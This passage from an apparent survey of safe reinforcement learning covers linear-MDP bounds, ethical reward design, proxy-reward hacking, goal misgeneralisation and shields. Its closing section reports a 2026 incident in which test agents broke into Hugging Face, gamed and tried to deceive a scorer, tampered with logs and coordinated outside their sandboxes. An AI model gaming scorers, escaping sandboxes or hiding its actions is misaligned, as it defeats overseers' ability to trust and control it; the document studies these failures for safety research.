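r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ρ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′).

Take any estimate V of the values of states, however bad. Its Bellman update is

r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a) · [ρ + γ Σₛ′ μ(s′) V(s′)],

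which is again linear in the features. The approximation error of Chen and colleagues is therefore zero. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

Steier gives a bound of order d³H⁴/ε² episodes for linear MDPs, compared with SAH³/ε² for a table. With 100 features, four actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants, the linear bound is five times the tabular one for a million states and 1/200 of it for a billion. A designer can combine the linear bound with the embedding theorem if an ethical weight exists and its margin exceeds ε.

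Preference learning extends in a similar way. If people's rewards depend on d features, the number of runs they have to judge depends on d instead of the size of the reward table. With two features, parcels delivered and flower beds trampled, the robot can work out the return of every run from comparisons involving two well-chosen runs and a fixed one, however many cells the building has. Wang, Liu and Jin's reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning still applies.

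When learning from a fixed set of answers, the number needed grows with the number of features, d, instead of the number of state-action pairs, SA. The recordings don't have to contain the best route, because the learner can find out as much about what a delivery is worth from a roundabout run that reaches the door, after adjusting for discounting. But if the features leave out the gas pipe, the learner can't find out what people think of a burst pipe, however many answers it has.

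The features must be known in advance and fit the real environment. Steier warns that applying these bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can create false confidence. As a check, he suggests fitting linear values to data from a random policy and measuring how far those values violate the Bellman equation on new data. If the violations grow with the number of steps, the linear model is wrong.

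### Why good features are not enough

Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang showed in 2019 that, depending on the transitions, a learner can need more than features that represent the optimal action values well. A simple version of their argument uses a maze.

1. A robot passes 30 junctions and turns left or right at each. One of the 2³⁰ routes, about a billion, ends at a parcel worth 1. Without discounting, the optimal value of a turn is 1 if the parcel lies beyond it and 0 otherwise.
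2. Give every turn a list of 8,300 features of total length 1. With that many features, we can choose the lists so that any two turns at the same depth are almost perpendicular, with a dot product between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. At each depth, use the features of the correct turn as the weights. The estimated value is then 1 for the correct turn and within 0.1 of 0 for all the others.

These features represent every optimal value to within 0.1, and a robot given the weights would walk straight to the parcel. But the features would work equally well wherever the parcel was, so they don't help the robot find it. Without the weights, the robot has to try about half a billion routes on average.

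Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2020 that planning can require exponentially many queries to a simulator even when the features represent the optimal values exactly. A linear MDP avoids this problem because its transitions must also be linear in the features. In the maze, every turn leads to a different place, so a linear MDP would need about as many features as there are places.

Comparisons of complete runs don't make the search any easier. A learner that sees the rewards could simulate the answers of a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the answers add no information beyond the rewards. But a person who knows the maze can show the way, and one demonstration, or advice at each of the 30 junctions, replaces half a billion attempts. In such problems, human help makes an agent more capable as well as better aligned.

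### What theorems about small problems are for

Kosoy, whose delegating agent avoids traps by asking an advisor, sees regret bounds as steps towards a theory of safe agents. She separates stating a guarantee that would make any agent safe and capable from finding an efficient algorithm that satisfies it. She thinks much of the progress on algorithms can come from general learning theory.

She doesn't expect a powerful agent to store an explicit list of hypotheses. Human brains and deep learning show that powerful learning algorithms exist, but no algorithm can learn everything, so there must be some class of problems that these learners are good at. She thinks this class probably has a simple mathematical description because the learners are so general. One structure she suggests is a hierarchy of small MDPs in which higher levels change more slowly than lower ones. An agent might be able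 to control such a world without considering its states one by one.

Critics object that a regret bound expresses the safety we want without showing that any powerful learner meets the bound. For example, an agent with low regret won't seize its own off switch if doing so would greatly reduce its true reward, but someone still has to prove that the agent has low regret.

One critic expects that proof to require solving the whole alignment problem. On this view, a learner that can build a rich model of the world will probably have to pursue goals of its own, such as understanding things, and may seize the off switch to do so. Any proof of low regret would then need a lemma that the learner's internal goals match its objective, and anyone who could prove that lemma would no longer need the regret bound. The critic also notes that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo,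 and doubts that anyone will find one for a human-level learner.

Kosoy replies that the lemma would itself be a kind of performance guarantee, and that the lack of a proof today doesn't mean none exists. A theorem can also cover concepts its author never imagined, just as AlphaGo's programmers didn't have to foresee its strategies.

Tabular bounds give little evidence about powerful learners, as critics say. Kosoy's 2019 bound is already impractical with 1,000 hypotheses, and a network can represent far more. Tabular impossibility results are more useful, because a learner that works in all large environments must also work in small ones. A bigger network therefore can't choose safely between two identical doors without advice or prior knowledge, and it can't tell apart two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. These theorems identify help that agents of any architecture will need from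 people.

### Reward and what a network learns to pursue

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Policy-gradient methods, which are common for training networks, adjust the parameters after each action by

α × reward × ∇ log π(a | s),

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. In the simplest version, "reward" here is the return that followed the action. It determines how strongly the update reinforces whatever led to the action, but the network doesn't have to represent it or aim for it.

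Suppose an agent in the Public Civility Game has a one in a million chance per run of pushing the garbage into a basket. Over 100,000 runs, it has a 90% chance of never doing so. In that case it never receives the bonus, and raising the ethical weight can't teach it to bin the garbage. The embedding theorem is still true, because binning is still optimal, but it doesn't describe what the agent's network learns.

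Turner concludes from the same mechanism that if an agent never tampers with its reward signal during training, the training never reinforces tampering, even if the agent could work out that tampering would increase its reward. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't contradict this, because it applies only if the agent keeps trying every action, including tampering.

Turner's argument shows that reward need not become an agent's goal, but it doesn't rule this out, and it is weaker for agents that plan. Many of the agents in the tabular proofs search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so they aim for predicted reward by construction. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that when human evaluators make mistakes, training can favour a model that works out what will earn a high reward over one that is honest.

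A guarantee could also cover only the agent's behaviour, since its goal may not matter if the behaviour is good enough. Under Brown and colleagues' definition, two networks that choose the same actions in every state are equally aligned, whatever their goals. But training shows how a network behaves only in the states it encounters there, and networks with different goals may behave differently in other states.

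Qian and colleagues bound how much more value an agent's actions lose in deployment than in training. One part of the bound grows with the difference between the two environments, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one environment's outcomes into the other's. The other part depends on the learner and includes a measure of how easily its value functions can fit random noise. The bound assumes that similar states have similar values, so it gives little protection if a safe state and a fatal one look almost alike to the network.

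More training doesn't entirely remove the second part, because it includes the term L H √(2 log A), where L measures how strongly a change in policy affects which states the agent visits. With H = 20 steps and A = 4 actions, this term is about 33L however long the agent trains. In experiments with deep Q-networks on two small grid problems, agents made worse choices when the environment changed, and varying the environment during training improved their choices, as the theory suggests.

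## What happened when the methods were tried in deep reinforcement learning

The embedding theorem requires a learner that finds an optimal policy. In 2025, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues dropped this requirement in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*. They chose the ethical weight by training networks at different weights and checking how the networks behaved.

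### Finding the ethical weight by search

The deep reinforcement learning experiment uses a larger version of the apple-gathering game. Five agents gather apples for 500 steps, and each needs 40 apples to survive. Strong agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple and weak ones in 15%, so the weak ones can survive only if the strong ones donate to a shared box. An agent gains 1 for each apple it collects, and loses 1 for each donation and for each step it spends below 40 apples. The ethical rewards are the same as in the small game. The game has more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for a Q-table.

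The method has three steps.

1. Train a reference policy with a lexicographic learner that ranks the ethical reward above the task. Its ethical return becomes the target.
2. Search for the weight between 0 and 10. Train agents at the midpoint of the range and compare their total ethical return with the target. If the difference is less than 4, the weight passes and becomes the new upper end. Otherwise it becomes the new lower end. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.2.
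3. Build the environment with the lowest weight that passed, and let new agents learn in it.

With two strong agents, the search accepted weights of 5 and 2.5 but rejected every lower weight it tried, so the final weight was 2.5. With four strong agents, the final weight was 1.72.

| | Two strong, three weak | Four strong, one weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical weight | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| Runs in which all survive, reference policy | 100% | 99% |
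| Runs in which all survive, new agents | 100% | 98% |
| Runs in which all survive, no ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| Weak agents' task return, reference policy | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Weak agents' task return, new agents | −9.8 | −18.1 |

The ethical rewards worked, but the weak agents did worse than under the reference policy, especially when there was only one of them. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that the strong agents had learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the weak ones. Since an agent loses 1 point of reward on every step that it has fewer than 40 apples, the weak agent probably also waited longer for help.

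The search could not have caught this, because it checks only the sum of all the agents' ethical returns. With four strong agents, the weak agent's ethical return fell from 0.83 to 0, but the strong agents' ethical returns rose by 1.03 in total. The sum therefore rose by only 0.2, well within the tolerance of 4, which is more than half of what a strong agent contributes.

The aim here is also weaker than the guarantee in the single-agent theorem, where every optimal policy is ethical. With several agents, the aim is only that at least one Nash equilibrium is ethical, so the agents could still settle in an unethical one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The binary search also assumes that all weights above some threshold work and all weights below it fail. If a network trains badly at a weight that works, the search rejects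 that weight and tries higher ones.

The new agents learned with a different algorithm from the one used in the search, but both algorithms are versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, so the result is weaker evidence about other learners. Each search took six training runs of about 70 million steps, plus 80 million steps for the reference policy.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* that moving to deep learning "sacrifices convergence guarantees". In an earlier version, *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) replace the original goal with an ε-ethical environment, in which some set of policies leaves each agent within ε of the best ethical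 return it could get by changing its own policy.

Both versions obtain the reference policy by training with a very large weight, which the 2025 results show is risky. Under the large weight, one agent had a task return of −250 and an ethical return of 20.1. At a weight of 1.6, its returns were −180 and 20.7, both better. A single agent that learned exactly could never do worse on both returns at a larger weight. With several agents, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, so these results don't prove that the networks failed. But they fit the paper's warning that large rewards make deep learning unstable and can lead agents to neglect their own task.

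### Ranking objectives with a network

The lexicographic learner used for the newer reference policy extends LPPO, one of the algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. LPPO's convergence proof guarantees only a policy within some error of a local or global lexicographic optimum. The error depends partly on how well the networks can represent values and policies.

The guarantee is considerably weaker because it is only local. For example, the robot loses 1 for crossing the flowers and earns 3 for helping an injured person on the other side. If it helps in fewer than a third of the runs in which it crosses, crossing less often improves its ethical return. Once it never crosses, getting better at helping doesn't change that return. No small change then improves the policy, although a robot that always crossed and helped would do much better.

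Tercan and Prabhu (2024) are more pessimistic in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the few earlier lexicographic methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply, and note that some agents never reach their goal. They study problems with thresholds, where an objective stops mattering once the agent has achieved enough of it. The right action then depends on how much the agent has already achieved, which the current state may not record. This objection doesn't rule out a convergence proof for objectives without thresholds.

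Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, whose survival-game experiment appeared earlier, avoid the difficulty by giving the network those running totals. In their main test, the agent may kill at most one harmless creature per run. The task return counts in full while the agent stays within that limit and for almost nothing once it exceeds it. They compared this rule with an expected-cost constraint and with a weighted reward, over about 2,400 runs each:

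| Training method | Task return | Runs over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on each run | 34.2 | 0.4% |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% |
| Weighted reward | 35.3 | 13.8% |

An agent without ethical training had a return of 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of runs. A network given the running totals but trained on a weighted reward did not show the same improvement, so Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the objective. The result is good, but it is a measured frequency rather than a guarantee. A shield with an exact model could have ruled out the remaining 0.4%.

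They also tried learning the rule from comparisons, which a program generated from the rule itself. In one task, the example runs never contained more than one violation. The learned network then scored some runs with three violations higher than comparable runs with one (−21.9 against −26.2). The comparisons were all consistent with the true rule, but they didn't cover the runs that the network scored incorrectly.

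### Watering tomatoes and blocking traffic

Some early safety tests for deep agents used environments small enough for tabular methods. In 2017, Leike and colleagues published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grids that score an agent on both the reward it receives and a measure hidden from it. Standard deep agents failed these tests.

In one grid, a robot waters tomatoes, but it also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. Replacing the network with a table wouldn't help, because Q-learning would converge to the optimal policy for the proxy reward rather than the intended one.

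Laidlaw and colleagues used this grid and four larger problems to test their penalty for departing from a trusted policy's occupancy measure. The larger problems are controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and training a chatbot. In the traffic problem, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is for low total commuting time, and the proxy reward is for high average speed. Cars that optimise the proxy block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone trying to join it waits indefinitely.

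The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Problem | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
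| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In every problem, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the trusted policy, while training with the occupancy penalty did better. The penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin problem, but only 11% in the pandemic problem. On the tomato grid, it beat training on the true reward, which shows that the network trained on the true reward had not found the best policy.

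The insulin problem also shows why penalising actions can fail. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes the action probabilities only a little, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The theorem's bound uses the exact χ² divergence, which nobody can compute in problems this large, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the trusted policy's. Its output estimates the natural logarithm of how many times as often the new policy visits a pair, and the penalty grows with the exponential of that output. If the new policy visits a dangerous state 1,000 times as often as the trusted one, the correct output is 6.9. If the discriminator outputs 4.6 instead, which corresponds to a ratio of 100, the penalty is ten times too small. The bound holds for the true divergence,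 and the experiments don't show how far the estimate can be from it in a rare state.

The results are also somewhat better than a designer could expect in practice, because they come from the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have little need for a proxy. The theorem can be used to choose a strength, but that strength depends on the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. In the experiments, the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the action penalties, so a poor choice of strength does less harm with them.

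For the chatbot, even the "true" reward was a larger learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train directly on it because they found that, with enough optimisation, the chatbot could exploit it too.

### Helping someone build a house

Assistance games, where only the human knows the shared reward, seemed impractical for large problems because the assistant has to plan while uncertain about the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set up such a game in Minecraft, where players build with blocks. A person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to work out which one. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players receive a reward of 1 whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake.

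PPO failed at first. An untrained assistant nearly always puts blocks in the wrong place, so it soon learned to build almost nothing. Extra incentives raised the share of the house it built to 7%. One of these rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because an assistant might then stop the person from building to do the work itself.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these estimates to plan. On houses it had not seen in training, the assistant built 27% of each house on average and reduced the number of actions a simulated person took from 200 to 158.

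The assistant also needs a model of the human, and the experiments tested the standard models against real people, which is rarely done. People had completed 42% of a house after five minutes.

| Simulated person | House completed after five minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Maximises reward, with some randomness | 96% |
| Imitates recorded players | 17% |
| Imitates recorded players and also plans | 44% |

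The first of these approximates Boltzmann rationality, the assumption behind many of the reward-learning results. It was the worst of the eight models tested at predicting what people would do next. The imitation model predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated. The combination of imitation and planning matched people's speed and generally produced the best assistants, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it for a study with real players.

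Those players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the others.

The theory of assistance games predicts this last behaviour, because a correction is evidence about the goal. But the formal results assume an assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans perfectly. Here a network approximates the updating and the planning, and no theorem bounds its errors.

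Training the network to predict goals also requires the correct goal for every practice run. This is easy to supply for houses because the program picks them from a list. For human values, the designer would need a large and accurate set of examples of what people want, which is the information the assistant is supposed to discover. The measurements also all concern building, so they provide little evidence about whether the assistant would accept shutdown when it was confident and wrong.

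### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The reward was wrong in the tomato grid, but deep agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

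The researchers then put the coin in random places. Agents often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers counted this separately from failures of skill, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward in every training level, so the training data can't distinguish them, as with the two rewards in the lift. A tabular agent would perform poorly in a level it had never seen, because its table would have no useful entries for the new states. A network, however, carries both its skills and the wrong goal over to the new level.

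More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere. The network needed far less data than the tabular convergence theorem would require, since the theorem assumes that the agent visits every position of the coin. However, to vary the training this way, someone has to realise that the position of the coin matters.

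*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for a training objective that makes better use of rare informative levels. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it there. The agent loses 10 in that level but only 0.01 on average. A learner that comes within 0.05 of the best average return may therefore have learned the wrong goal. If we instead train the agent to minimise its highest regret in any level, the loss of 10 counts in full.

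The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when a learner approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. The guarantee covers imperfect learners, but it depends on having levels that separate the two goals. In grid experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

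An agent could also ask for help when a level looks unfamiliar, as the agents with mentors do. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several rules for when a CoinRun agent should ask. Help improved performance under all of them, but the rules that relied on the network's internal state made the agent ask only after it had gone wrong.

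Trinh and Nguyen found that the agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could always succeed without looking for it. The network therefore represents a level with the coin in a new place much like any other level, so it lacks the reliable measure of unfamiliarity that the theorems on asking for help assume. Asking too late is tolerable if the agent only misses a coin, but a robot at the door to a lift shaft has to ask before it acts.

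### Rules that override the network

Shields lose less in the move to deep learning, as the tests of probabilistic shielding showed. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines a simpler filter with norms learned from people's behaviour. Written rules list the permitted actions in each state. If the network chooses another action, the program replaces it with the closest permitted one.

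The learned norms are softer. An agent that breaks one loses its "reputation", a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its positive rewards. Good behaviour gradually restores it. On a grid of 49 states, where the learned norm is to keep off the grass, Varys and colleagues calculate how the return of each route depends on the time needed to recover a lost reputation:

| Steps to recover | Straight across the grass | Partly across the grass | Around the grass |
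| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The designer therefore has to search for a recovery time, much as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues search for a weight. If the recovery time is too short, the agent tramples the grass early and has regained its reputation by the time it collects the main reward.

The method was also tested in a traffic simulator with continuous states. In the reported results, written rules alone led to antisocial driving, while learned norms alone could lead the agent to break safety rules.

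The filter guarantees that the agent never takes a forbidden action, whatever the network has learned. But unlike the shields described earlier, it doesn't check where a permitted action might lead. If the rules forbid collisions but allow a car to approach a junction too fast, the car can reach a state where every action ends in a collision. The people who write the rules have to foresee such states.

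### Language-model agents and their scorers

Laidlaw and colleagues expected penalties on actions and penalties on occupancy to have different effects once language models acted over many turns or used tools. Such agents are now common, and an incident in July 2026 shows how much their situation can differ from a finite MDP.

During a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Their investigation involved only six days at OpenAI, so their account of the agents' motives is provisional.

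Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents took part in the activity under investigation. Each was supposed to work in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

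Several assumptions of the tabular proofs don't hold here. An MDP's reward is a fixed function that the agent can't alter, but the score in this test came from a program that the agents could study and try to deceive. If we included the program's state in the MDP, deceiving the program might be the optimal policy, in which case a convergence theorem would predict cheating. It also isn't clear that the score was the agents' reward. They had learned their behaviour in earlier training and were acting in a new environment, as the CoinRun agents were when the coin moved.

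The proofs also assume a list of states and actions. An agent that can write and run its own programs has too many states and actions to check, and it can't try every action in every state without doing serious damage. Most of the theorems concern a single agent. The multi-agent embedding theorem requires each agent to have a policy that is best whatever the others do, which is unlikely when agents can share discoveries and divide up the work.

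A designer could still have stated the most relevant requirement, that the agents must not contact machines outside their sandboxes. A shield could enforce it, but the proof would cover only the routes out of the sandbox that the designer had modeled.
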